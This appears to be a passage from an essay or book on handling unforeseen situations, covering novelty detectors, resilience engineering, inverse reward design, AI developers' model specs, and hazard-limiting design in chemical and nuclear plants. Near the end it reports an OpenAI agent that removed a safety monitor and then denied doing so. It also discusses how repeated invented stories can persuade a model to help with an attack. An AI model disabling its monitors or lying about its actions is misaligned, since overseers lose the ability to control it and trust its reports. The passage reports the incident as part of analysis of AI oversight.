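Researchers test detectors by training a network on one collection of images and then mixing in images from others. They usually report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a more unusual score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. They also set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, and report how many unfamiliar ones it accepts. For the car above, that threshold would cause 1,800 false alarms an hour.

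Near novelty resembles the training data, while far novelty differs from it plainly. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, compared 23 detectors and added an extreme category. One of their tests used a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The extreme images were handwritten digits and small grey pictures of clothes. Averaging their results within each category gives these AUROC figures:

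| Detector | Near | Far | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 73% | 81% | 80% |
| Energy score | 54% | 51% | 19% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 77% | 94% | 99% |
| Mahalanobis distance, rescaled features | 81% | 92% | 96% |
| PRISM | 76% | 94% | 99.5% |

PRISM, the researchers' own method, combines features from several depths of the network and measures how far they are from the known classes and from the main patterns in the training data. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, it missed none of the extreme images, 30% of the far ones and 77% of the near ones. The energy score did far worse than guessing on the extreme images, and by that measure most of the digits and clothes looked more familiar than real ImageNet photographs.

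Detectors built on newer kinds of model have the same weakness. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) describes a detector built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When the familiar data were the small photographs of CIFAR-100, the detector missed 0.01% of handwritten digits but 60% of images from CIFAR-10, a similar collection with different classes.

Part of the gap between near and far novelty follows from how they are defined. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explain that the standard benchmark sorts collections into near and far by content when the familiar data are CIFAR images, but by how hard they are to detect when the familiar data are ImageNet photographs. Near novelty is therefore harder to detect by definition for ImageNet, but the CIFAR results suggest that it is also harder when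 the sorting is based on content.

The ranking of detectors can also reverse when the network changes. Park and colleagues report an average AUROC of 84% for the energy score and 67% for Mahalanobis distance on five collections of unfamiliar images. Krumpl and colleagues' figures for the same five collections average 53% and 87%. Both teams used the same network design and familiar images, but different trained copies of the network. An engineer who picks a detector from a published ranking therefore has to test it on the network the car will use.

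Performance also depends on the type of image. Output confidence averaged 81% on natural photographs but 58% on medical images, where PRISM reached 95%. But on the near images for CIFAR-100, output confidence scored 80% and PRISM 74%. Krumpl and colleagues found that no method was best everywhere.

Some of the misses are debatable. In one case, the benchmark labels a photograph "black olives" and counts it as unfamiliar, although it shows a pizza, which the network was trained to recognize.

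### Why no detector can work everywhere

These uneven results have a theoretical explanation. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that detection is not learnable in general. Detection is "learnable" if, as the number of familiar examples grows, a detector's error approaches the lowest that any detector of its type could achieve, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, the best boundary between them depends on how common each is in the overlap, but the training data contain no information about the unfamiliar ones.

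Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that detection can remain impossible even if no input is both familiar and unfamiliar and the learner can collect as many examples as each case requires. This disproved a conjecture by Fang's team. Any finite set of examples fits many different boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and the learner cannot tell from the examples which one is right.

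Further assumptions make detection learnable again. The easiest to picture is that every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one. A detector can then safely accept anything within τ of a familiar example it has seen. As examples accumulate, the accepted regions cover nearly all familiar inputs. If the familiar inputs also fit within a region of known size, engineers can calculate in advance how many examples they need. Instead of a gap, they can assume that familiar and unfamiliar inputs have smooth probability distributions that do not overlap.

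Fang and colleagues show that one common type of neural network can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs that are separate from the familiar ones if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that the result gives little practical reassurance. The theory also supports detecting images that differ clearly from the training data in both content and style, which matches the good results for far novelty.

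Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may succeed on benchmarks because the benchmark data happen to have helpful properties, such as a gap. That is plausible, but it is a weak reason to rely on a detector in unforeseen situations. To check for the gap, engineers would need examples of inputs they have not thought of. Even if the gap exists, they might need an impractical number of examples, because combinations of image features multiply as quickly as combinations of road conditions.

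### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Joris Guérin and colleagues argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) that even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not be a perfect safety monitor. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct, and the ideal monitor as one that rejects everything outside that scope. Because the scope is specific to each model, retraining the network changes what the monitor should reject.

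In the runway experiment, the monitors rejected many images the network got right and accepted some it got wrong. In heavy fog, the network was still right on 70.7% of images, but the input monitor rejected 94.7% of them. The network was wrong on nearly 18% of the ordinary test images that all three monitors accepted.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) also argue, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, that the common scores measure something other than unfamiliarity. Some measure uncertainty, but a network can be uncertain about a familiar sight, such as a distant figure that might be a pedestrian or a post. Others measure distance between features, but a network keeps mainly the features that help it tell its classes apart. The features of a shop-window dummy lying in the road might therefore resemble those of an ordinary pedestrian, and the detector might not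 flag it. Li and colleagues found that larger models and more data did not remove the problem.

One reply is to judge monitors by the harm they prevent, whatever they are designed to detect. The three measures in the runway experiment come closer to this because they count the network's errors instead of its unfamiliar inputs. But they treat all errors alike, so a slightly misplaced box counts as much as a missed runway. They also omit the harm an alarm can cause. That harm may be small if an aircraft can safely abandon the landing and try again, but larger if a car brakes hard in traffic.

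Judging by errors also works only in situations that testers have collected and labelled, and detecting unfamiliar inputs was meant to help with the rest. Nobody knew that the runway network would cope with most foggy images until Dario and colleagues tried it. Before such a test, a correct answer in fog would have been partly luck, and rejecting the image would have been a sensible precaution. Afterwards, engineers can decide whether the network is good enough in fog and adjust the monitor to match. Input monitors are therefore most useful in conditions that nobody has tested yet, provided that those conditions are unfamiliar enough to detect and the system can tolerate the false alarms.

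## The case for relying on judgement

After a detector raises an alarm about an unfamiliar situation, someone or something still has to decide what to do. A fixed fallback, such as stopping, is often good enough, but not always. Supporters of judgement argue that where no instruction applies, only an agent that understands what safety is for can act well. Suppose that weed blocks a reactor's cooling intake and no procedure covers this. The operators have no steps to follow, but if they know that the procedures exist to keep water flowing past the fuel, they will look for water elsewhere, perhaps from a fire engine.

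Safety researchers developed this argument for people, and some AI developers now apply it to their models.

### Resilience engineering

Resilience engineering is the study of how people and organisations keep complex systems working through surprises. Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and STPA's developer, Nancy Leveson, helped edit the field's founding book, *Resilience Engineering* (2006). In Hollnagel's version, as *Defining the boundaries and operational concepts of resilience* summarises it, the question is whether an organisation can anticipate events, monitor for them, respond and learn.

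Woods (2018) points out in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* that every system has finite resources in a changing world, so events will eventually push it past the range it can handle. A brittle system then collapses quickly, while one with graceful extensibility stretches by finding new resources, changing its priorities or reorganising who does what. When a mass casualty event overwhelms an emergency department, for example, staff might call in colleagues, treat patients in corridors and postpone everything that can wait. Safety margins are less flexible because each covers only one kind of load, so spare beds don't help with a shortage of nurses.

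In the abstract of a lecture, Woods adds that systems are more brittle than the people responsible for them realise, but fail less often than they would by design alone, because staff make up for what the design doesn't handle. If so, a good safety record partly reflects the work of the staff. A company that automates their jobs could lose this protection, and it could not foresee the loss from its past record.

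Woods describes three ways in which the ability to stretch breaks down:

- Responses run out because trouble spreads faster than people can react.
- Groups work at cross-purposes, as when a hospital ward protects its own beds by refusing patients and leaves the emergency department full.
- People keep to an outdated approach and explain away evidence against it. Woods's example is the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

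### What designers have to provide

Designers cannot write a procedure for an event nobody has imagined, but they can give staff spare capacity, early warning when that capacity is running out, and authority to depart from procedure.

Suppose that 20 people answer calls from robotaxis that need help, and that each call takes three minutes. Together they can handle 400 calls an hour. Normally 300 come in, so on average 15 people are busy and five are idle, and a manager under pressure to save money might cut those five jobs. Then a power cut puts the traffic lights out. Over the next ten minutes the call rate rises steadily to 400 an hour, and all 20 people are busy. Woods calls this saturation, meaning that current demands have used up the capacity to respond to new ones.

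If the manager asks for reinforcements at that point, and they take 20 minutes to start work, 33 cars will be waiting by then. If the manager asks when 17 people are busy, only 16 cars will be waiting. But 17 people will also be busy during many ordinary rushes, so reinforcements will sometimes come when they aren't needed.

Staff also need permission to use what they have. A supervisor who is allowed to tell every car in the district to park could clear the queue in one step, but one who needs head office's approval may get it too late. However, 200 parked cars could block the streets that fire engines need, which is the problem of cross-purposes again. It is therefore safer to let staff depart from a procedure if they know why it exists and what other groups are trying to do.

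Some companies that run large internet services get practice from small failures, which they accept even during important periods. According to Woods, they then hold detailed reviews that blame nobody. They expect the next failure to be quite different, so they aim to build general skills, such as recognising an anomaly, coordinating a response and stopping the trouble from spreading.

### Measuring the ability to adapt

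An auditor can test a relief valve by raising the pressure, but has no similar way to test whether a team will cope with something that nobody, including the auditor, has thought of. The word "resilience" is also ambiguous. *Network resilience* (2020) reports more than 70 definitions in the scientific literature, and *Government Actions and Their Relation to Resilience in Healthcare* warns that people often conflate four meanings: rebounding from a disturbance, withstanding it, stretching to meet it, and staying adaptable over the long term. A hospital that recovers quickly from power cuts may be unable to stretch in an epidemic. Hollnagel holds that one can say at most that an organisation has the potential to perform resiliently. This does little to help a regulator decide whether to approve a plant.

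Woods responds by proposing to measure the risk of saturation, comparing remaining capacity with what current and approaching events will require. This is easy in the call centre, and a regulator could set a minimum for spare capacity. But it answers only part of the criticism, because the number of idle staff indicates whether people will have time to think, not whether they will find the right response. It is also the wrong measure if the surprise is a failure of the telephone network.

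Auditors can check some of the arrangements that make adaptation possible. *A Systems‐Based Approach for Analyzing Interorganizational Coordination Within Port Risk Control Structures* examines whether the organisations in a port have clear accountability, predictable behaviour and a common understanding of events. Where predictability is poor, nobody has set the thresholds at which someone must act. An auditor can find that gap without knowing what the next emergency will be.

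Reliance on adaptation can also become an excuse for not fixing the system. According to *The rise of resilient healthcare research during COVID-19*, front-line staff constantly had to make short-term adjustments during the pandemic and became physically and emotionally exhausted.

### From the toaster to Deep Blue

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky make a case for something like judgement in machines. They begin with machines that rely entirely on their designers' foresight. Nuclear engineers imagine valves and computers failing, and design the reactor so that these failures do not end in catastrophe. The designer of a toaster imagines bread next to a heating element. Nothing inside the toaster represents its purpose, so if someone puts cloth in it, the toaster heats the cloth and may set it on fire.

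The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not store a good move for every position because there are far too many positions. A program that relied on their choices would also have played no better than they did, and none of them could have beaten Kasparov. They let the program choose its own moves instead. This meant giving up the ability to predict particular moves, but they had good reason to believe that the program's choices would tend to lead to a win.

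Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect the same trade-off in an AI system that acts in thousands of settings, including some that no human has encountered. There may be "no local specification of good behavior", meaning no simple description of the right actions themselves. Designers would then have to specify good behaviour by its consequences, for example as actions whose results do not harm people. That works only if the system can predict the consequences of its actions. Engineers could not verify the system's behaviour in every situation, so they would have to verify what it is trying to do.

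Bostrom and Yudkowsky admit that it is uncomfortable to promise that a system is safe without knowing how it will behave. They compare this to an engineer who has no idea whether an aeroplane will flap its wings or fill itself with helium, but promises that the design is very safe. Such a promise is worth something only if it comes from a procedure that never passes an unsafe system. They describe the need for that procedure but do not supply one.

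### Would enforced limits be enough?

A supporter of runtime assurance can accept every step of this argument except the last, because engineers may be able to list unacceptable outcomes and block them even if nobody can list the right actions. For example, nobody could specify Deep Blue's good moves in advance, but a simple program can reject its illegal moves without any information about its strategy, because the rules of chess completely define which moves are legal. Auto GCAS similarly keeps an F-16 from flying into the ground, whatever the pilot intends.

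This objection is good wherever instruments can measure the harm, but weaker for an AI model that tidies a company's files. Engineers can stop the model from deleting more than 100 files a day, which prevents a mass deletion, but one of those 100 may be the only record of a patient's allergy. A ban on all deletion would protect the record but make the model much less useful. To block only the harmful deletions, a monitor would have to recognise them, and the engineers would need to trust the monitor's judgement instead of the model's.

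The Deep Blue example therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one Bostrom and Yudkowsky draw. Engineers need to verify a system's aims when it can cause harm that they cannot express as a limit. They can leave other harms to monitors, which are much easier to check than aims.

Good aims are not enough either. The operators at Moerdijk were trying to restart their plant safely when they added heat, but they had a false belief about the catalyst. Chess makes this problem look easier than it is, because programmers can let a program play thousands of games and count its wins. Nobody can run thousands of real emergencies to find out whether an AI system's predictions of harm are correct.

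### Inverse reward design

A machine can treat its instructions as evidence of what its designer wants, rather than following them literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to reward functions, the formulas that assign points to a robot's behaviour. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She has only dirt and grass in mind when she writes the formula. The robot later encounters lava, to which her formula assigns an arbitrary value, and a robot that takes the formula literally may drive into it.

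The method assumes that Alice is likely to choose a formula to the extent that it produces good results, by her true standards, in the situations she considered. If V is the true value of the behaviour that a formula produces there, then:

P(Alice chooses the formula | her true goal) ∝ e^(βV)

The constant β represents how good Alice is at choosing formulas. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true goal, given the formula she chose.

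Suppose that Alice had two formulas to choose from. Formula A deducts 1 point for each square of dirt and 3 for each square of grass, and on her test map it sends the robot along ten squares of dirt. Formula B deducts 1 point for either, and sends the robot along a shortcut of two dirt squares and four grass squares. Alice chose A. If grass really costs her 3 points, the two routes are worth −10 and −14. With β = 1, the probability that she would choose A is:

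e⁻¹⁰ / (e⁻¹⁰ + e⁻¹⁴) ≈ 0.98

If Alice loses 1 point for grass, the routes are worth −10 and −6, and the probability is only 0.02. A robot that began with no preference between these two possible goals should now be 98% confident that she loses 3 points for grass. But it has learned nothing about lava, because neither route contained any. Alice would have made the same choice whether she wanted the robot to seek lava or avoid it.

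Now the robot has to choose between a short route, with four squares of dirt and two of lava, and a detour of ten squares of dirt. Suppose that it considers three values for lava equally likely:

| True value of a lava square | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| +9 | +14 | −10 |
| −1, the same as dirt | −6 | −10 |
| −11 | −26 | −10 |
| Average score | −6 | −10 |
| Worst score | −26 | −10 |

A robot that maximises its average score across the possible goals will drive through the lava, because averaging discards the information that those goals disagree. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route whose worst score is highest, so it takes the detour even though nobody mentioned lava.

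They tested the method on simulated grids. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also contained 5% lava. Cautious robots, which used the method, entered the lava less often than literal robots, which took the formula at face value. This held even when the robots had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers describing each square. Both kinds did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label some of the lava as the target. The cautious robot had a harder inference to make because the labels were not a simple weighted sum of the 50 numbers. In another test, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to another, and the cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

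The same caution makes the robot avoid good surprises. It would take the detour even if the unfamiliar squares held gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would solve this. This line of work has moved slowly towards realistic settings, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) still used a 12-by-12 grid.

A deeper limitation is that the true goal has to be among those the robot considers. The 2017 experiments used only goals that are weighted sums of measured features. If the robot described terrain by its red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of those values would capture what Alice wants. She no longer has to list lava as a hazard, but someone still has to choose a set of possible goals that includes avoiding it.

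### What AI developers have chosen

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it to train them. An earlier version was a list of separate principles. Anthropic replaced that list because it came to believe that models need to understand the reasons behind their instructions to act well in new situations.

Askell and Carlsmith, the new version's main writers, generally favour judgement over strict rules. They compare Claude to a senior professional, whom an employer would trust to work without a rigid checklist. They also think that training on a narrow rule can have broad effects. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help when people discuss their emotions, even when this is not in their interest, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person. They present this as a risk, not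 an experimental result.

The constitution still contains some rules, including a few hard constraints that apply in every situation, such as never giving significant help to a bioweapons attack. Claude should also not undermine appropriate human oversight, even when it is confident in its own reasoning, because a model's judgement would be a poor safeguard against flaws in that judgement. Askell and Carlsmith explain that training is imperfect, so a model may have harmful values or mistaken beliefs.

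OpenAI gives rules a larger role. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains the company's equivalent document. Hard rules bind everyone, while users and developers can change the defaults. When instructions conflict, the model follows a chain of command in which OpenAI ranks above developers and developers above users. OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want the model to pursue that goal autonomously. It argues that more intelligent models will still need explicit guidance, because intelligence alone does not determine how to trade one value against another.

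In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases people did not fully anticipate, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgement with its own. OpenAI's solution is for the model to point out what the user may have overlooked and leave the decision to them. For example, it might mention that the user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat that prediction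 as a decision not to send it.

This is sensible when the user is there to answer. It helps less when an agent encounters a surprise halfway through a long task, the user is unavailable, and waiting could also do harm.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The firmest principles are unchanged, and the document still consists of rules of action, whereas Claude's constitution emphasises character. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so readers learn little from them about difficult cases.

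### The advantages of rules

Despite their argument about unforeseen situations, Bostrom and Yudkowsky explain why predictability matters. Judges follow precedent even where a fresh decision might be better, because people need to know how courts will treat their contracts. A hospital that builds a service on an AI model similarly needs to know what the model will do.

Rules are also easier to check. To measure compliance with the Model Spec, OpenAI gives a model's response to an automated grader whose instructions include the Spec. The company tested its grading rubrics on responses that people had already labelled as compliant or not. Reasonable people would disagree more often about the labels if the standard were simply good judgement. However, such tests cover only situations that someone has thought to write down, which are the ones where a model least needs judgement.

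Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that clear rules make a model harder to manipulate. A person who wants help with an attack can invent a story in which the help prevents something worse and, if it fails, try another. If each story has a 1 in 1,000 chance of persuading the model, and the attempts are independent, the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. If the model refuses regardless of the reasons offered, inventing a better story doesn't help the attacker.

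But unlike a runtime monitor, a rule in a training document does not force the model to comply. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can produce the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week before the October revision, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

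Both companies reserve their firmest rules for a small number of severe harms and leave more room for judgement elsewhere. This division is reasonable because predictability matters most where mistakes do the most harm. But it depends on people being able to name the worst outcomes in advance. If a catastrophe is missing from the list of hard constraints, preventing it depends on the model's judgement and on any limits engineers have placed on what the model can do.

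## The case for limiting the harm a surprise can do

Judgement can fail, like every defence described so far. The harm that follows depends on what the system contains and what it can reach: how fast the car was going, how much poison was in the tank, how many files the AI model could delete. Some engineers and sociologists therefore want designers to assume that surprises will happen and to make them survivable. Some of them argue that nobody should build a system for which this is impossible.

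### Inherently safer design

In the early hours of 3 December 1984, a tank at Union Carbide's pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, released a cloud of toxic gas. Thousands of people died within hours, according to IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers. The tank held about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, which the factory made at one stage of its process and used at a later one. The factory had safety equipment, but IChemE's *Lessons Learned Database* records that the refrigeration, vent gas and flare systems were out of service and that the water spray could reach only low clouds.

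Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer at Imperial Chemical Industries, thought the factory should not have stored the 40 tonnes. Chemical Processing's *Bhopal Leaves a Lasting Legacy* gives his argument that storing the chemical was convenient but not essential. If the factory had used it as fast as it made it, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe.

Kletz had set out the principle in a 1977 lecture, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". His approach, inherently safer design, removes or reduces the source of danger instead of adding equipment to control it. AIChE (2012), the American counterpart of IChemE, lists four ways to do this. Engineers can keep less of a dangerous material, as Kletz proposed for Bhopal. They can substitute a safer one. NSPE's *How to Make Process Plants Inherently Safer* describes a way to make acrylonitrile, an ingredient of plastics, without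 hydrogen cyanide. They can use a dangerous material in a milder form, as Alfred Nobel did when he made dynamite by absorbing nitroglycerine in an inert material. Finally, they can remove needless complexity.

Keeping less of a hazardous chemical in a plant limits the harm from an accident, whatever the cause. Suppose that a plant uses one tonne of a toxic chemical an hour and makes it as needed, so that the connecting pipe holds only 15 seconds' supply, or about 4 kg. If the pipe breaks, whether from corrosion, sabotage or something nobody has imagined, the most that can escape is what the pipe holds plus what the plant makes before someone stops it. If stopping it takes ten minutes, about 170 kg will escape, less than half a percent of what the Bhopal tank held. Similarly, slowing a car from 50 to 30 km/h removes 64% of the energy of a crash, whether the cause is ice, a software fault or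 a costume that confuses the cameras.

The approach has limits. Petrol is useful because it burns, so no refinery can remove that danger. AIChE also warns that reducing one hazard can increase another or create a new one. For example, a site that stores less chlorine may need more deliveries by road.

Companies can also abandon the limit later. Many cut their stocks of dangerous intermediates within a year of Bhopal, according to Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*. Union Carbide promised to cut stocks at its West Virginia plant after a leak there in 1985. But Perrow (2011), in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, reports that the company soon resumed large-scale storage of methyl isocyanate. In 2008, when the plant had a new owner, an explosion there killed two workers and threatened to release 4,000 gallons of the chemical.

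### Normal accident theory

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, reached a more drastic conclusion after studying the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, summarises the theory that came out of that work. It says that serious accidents are inevitable, though perhaps rare, in systems with two properties:

- Interactive complexity: parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. A chemical plant that heats one stage with waste heat from another has this property, while an assembly line mostly does not.
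- Tight coupling: the process has little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can intervene. A dam is tightly coupled. A university is not, because it can replace an absent teacher or postpone a decision.

Perrow rates nuclear plants high on both interactive complexity and tight coupling. At Three Mile Island, four things failed, and operators could easily have handled any one alone. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made the accident worse, and more than half of the core melted.

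One of the four failures was in a newly installed safety device, and Perrow argues that safeguards can cause accidents as well as prevent them. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*).

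A safeguard is worth having only if it prevents more accidents than it causes. Suppose a plant averages one serious accident every 100 years, and a new device would prevent nine out of ten of them. If the device also causes one accident every 50 years, the total rises from 0.01 a year to 0.021. The device helps only if it causes fewer than 0.009 accidents a year, which engineers may find hard to establish because those accidents would come from interactions nobody has foreseen.

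Perrow concludes that where an accident could kill hundreds of people at once, society should abandon the system, scale it back sharply, or redesign it with simpler interactions and more slack. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) places existing nuclear plants among the systems to abandon, because their owners cannot divide them into modules that fail separately.

Dulac and colleagues call this too pessimistic. They argue that Perrow treats extra layers of protection as the only way to improve safety, when engineers can also remove hazards, separate parts and simplify designs. That criticism is only partly fair, since Perrow also recommends redesign. He and his critics disagree mainly about whether redesign can make the most dangerous systems safe enough.

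Calling accidents "inevitable" also leaves open how often they will happen. With 400 reactors, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a meltdown per reactor each year means one meltdown every two and a half years on average, while a 1 in 100,000 chance means one every 250 years. Perrow's theory does not establish which rate is right, and the case for abandoning the technology depends heavily on it.

Perrow also defines a normal accident as one that happens even though everyone tried hard to be safe. By that standard, he says, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Fukushima were not normal accidents, because managers made large, avoidable mistakes. The worst industrial disasters are therefore little evidence for his theory, but they are better evidence for his advice, because a plant that is safe only under excellent management will eventually be run by less capable managers.

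### The high-reliability reply

In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley began to study organisations that did dangerous work with surprisingly few accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes US aircraft carriers, where crews with little experience on average launch and land jets on a short, moving deck. About half the officers leave each year, so the crew trains constantly. Several people listen in on each critical step and speak up if anything sounds wrong. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has a duty to stop flight operations if they see danger, and nobody is punished for a false alarm.

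By April 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 landings on the USS Enterprise using cables that stop them on deck. Crews had adjusted the cable machinery about a million times to suit each aircraft, and the ship had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the loss rate is about three per million settings. The researchers estimated about one serious error per million for the whole fleet.

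Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that accidents destroyed 776 US Navy aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. These totals are not adjusted for changes in the amount of flying. Carriers also gained angled decks and better landing aids, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the way crews work.

Studies of safe organisations also lack the cases that accident investigations collect, and vice versa. Bourrier (2011) explains in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* that the Berkeley group deliberately picked organisations with excellent records. The group could not tell from these alone whether organisations with poor records had the same habits. Perrow complains that accident investigators blame whatever conditions they find at the scene without checking how many plants have the same conditions and no accident.

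Perrow also accused the Berkeley researchers of getting too close to the people they studied. Todd La Porte, one of the group's founders, saw their work as a continuation of Perrow's, but Perrow rejected this. *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia, 2009) reports that Perrow still believed normal accidents would happen whether or not an organisation followed high-reliability practices. Both sides could be right, since good practice may make accidents much rarer without eliminating them.

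Dulac and colleagues raise the more damaging objection that the organisations in the study were not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, so there is time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or divert the plane. On this reading, much of the safety comes from slack in the design, which is what Perrow recommended.

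### Equipment for any cause

The US nuclear industry followed similar reasoning after the Fukushima accident in 2011, when it bought portable pumps, generators and air compressors under a programme called FLEX (Diverse and Flexible Coping Strategies). According to Nuclear Engineering International, operators first rely on equipment already installed in the plant, then connect portable equipment kept on site, and finally bring in more from elsewhere.

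The NRC ordered plants to prepare for this in March 2012 and made the requirement a general regulation in 2019. The current text, in eCFR's *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events*, is formally about natural events such as floods and earthquakes, but operators do not have to predict which one will occur. They have to assume its effects: the plant has lost all alternating-current power and also its normal access to the water that carries away its heat. From that starting point, each operator must:

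- keep or restore cooling for the reactor core and the spent fuel pool, and keep the containment working, across the whole site at once;
- arrange outside help so that this can continue indefinitely;
- have equipment with enough capacity, and protect it reasonably against natural events as large as those in the design basis;
- train the staff who would use it;
- monitor the water level in the spent fuel pool remotely.

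The reactor with the weed-blocked intake shows how much such equipment can achieve. Its true probability of losing cooling was 1.11 × 10⁻⁴ per demand, and a second power supply reduced that by only 9%. Suppose the operators instead buy a portable pump that draws from a separate pond, and connect it in time in nine cases out of ten. The probability falls by 90%, to 1.11 × 10⁻⁵. A one-in-ten failure rate is poor by nuclear standards, but the pump helps whether the cause is weed, a power failure or something nobody has listed.

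This works only if the cause of the emergency does not also disable the pump. The regulation requires the equipment to be protected against the design-basis flood, so a larger flood, which the equipment is meant to help with, could wreck it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Safety inFLEXibility* adds that workers may be unable to cross flooded rooms to connect a generator, or may find that water has ruined the machine it was supposed to power. Storing equipment in several places, some well above any plausible flood, would reduce the risk of losing it but would not solve these other problems.

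The NRC is now reconsidering how it classifies rare events more generally. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2026) proposes sorting them by how often the initiating event occurs, with less demanding analysis for those beyond the design basis. The NRC expects to publish the final rule in December 2026. Sorting by frequency directs effort towards more likely events, but someone has to name each event and estimate its frequency. The FLEX requirement avoids this by starting from lost power and lost water.

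### Staged release

Designers can also limit harm by releasing a new system to only a few people at first. In a staged release, a company starts with a small fleet in a restricted area, expands only if the results are good, and keeps the ability to stop or go back. Similarly, according to Rochlin and colleagues, aircraft carrier crews spend weeks after a refit handling single aircraft before they gradually fill the deck. When the Navy shortened one ship's preparation by two weeks to save money, the risks to crew and equipment visibly increased.

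Suppose a faulty update makes driverless cars cause one fatal crash per 100,000 miles. Each car drives 200 miles a day, and after the first crash the company needs two days to find the fault and halt the fleet.

| Fleet | Average time to first fatal crash | Further fatal crashes expected before the halt |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cars | 25 days | 0.08 |
| 2,000 cars | 6 hours | 8 |

The small fleet prevents most of the crashes that would follow the first, though the first still comes after 100,000 miles on average in either case. A quick halt can have much the same effect. If the company could stop all 2,000 cars within an hour, it would expect only 0.17 further crashes.

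Reversing a change also takes preparation. A company has to keep the old software, and perhaps the human drivers, until it knows it no longer needs them. Some changes cannot be reversed. An AI developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one that other people have already downloaded.

A small first stage reveals few rare faults. In a fleet like Koopman's fleet B, with 100,000 causes of surprise, nearly all of them would not yet have appeared after a million miles. Other problems appear only at full size, such as hundreds of cars requesting help during the same power cut. Staging therefore works best if the company can still halt the fleet quickly after the last expansion.

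### What the limits cost

Holding back a system also holds back its benefits. At the American death rate that RAND used, human drivers would kill about 11 people in a billion miles. Leaving those miles to human drivers during a delay would lead to five or six more deaths if driverless cars are half as deadly, and would prevent about 11 if they are twice as deadly. A cautious company will not know at the start whether its delay is saving lives or losing them, and people who die in ordinary crashes during the delay are much less likely to make the news than those a robotaxi kills.

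Limits also reduce performance. A car restricted to 30 km/h needs 20 minutes for a 10 km trip that would take 12 minutes at 50 km/h. Perrow says Canadian reactors are reportedly more forgiving than American ones but much less efficient. He adds that American companies enlarged a small, safer naval design to an unsafe size because big plants produced cheaper power.

Forbidding a system does the most harm when people replace it with something worse. Ohio University's *Book Review* of Perrow's *Normal Accidents* points out that the book omits the main harm from burning fossil fuels, because that harm is spread widely and happens in normal operation. A country that closed its reactors on Perrow's advice and burned more coal would exchange a small chance of catastrophe for certain, continuous damage. Perrow considers risks to bystanders and future generations the least acceptable, but air pollution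 and climate change harm both groups.

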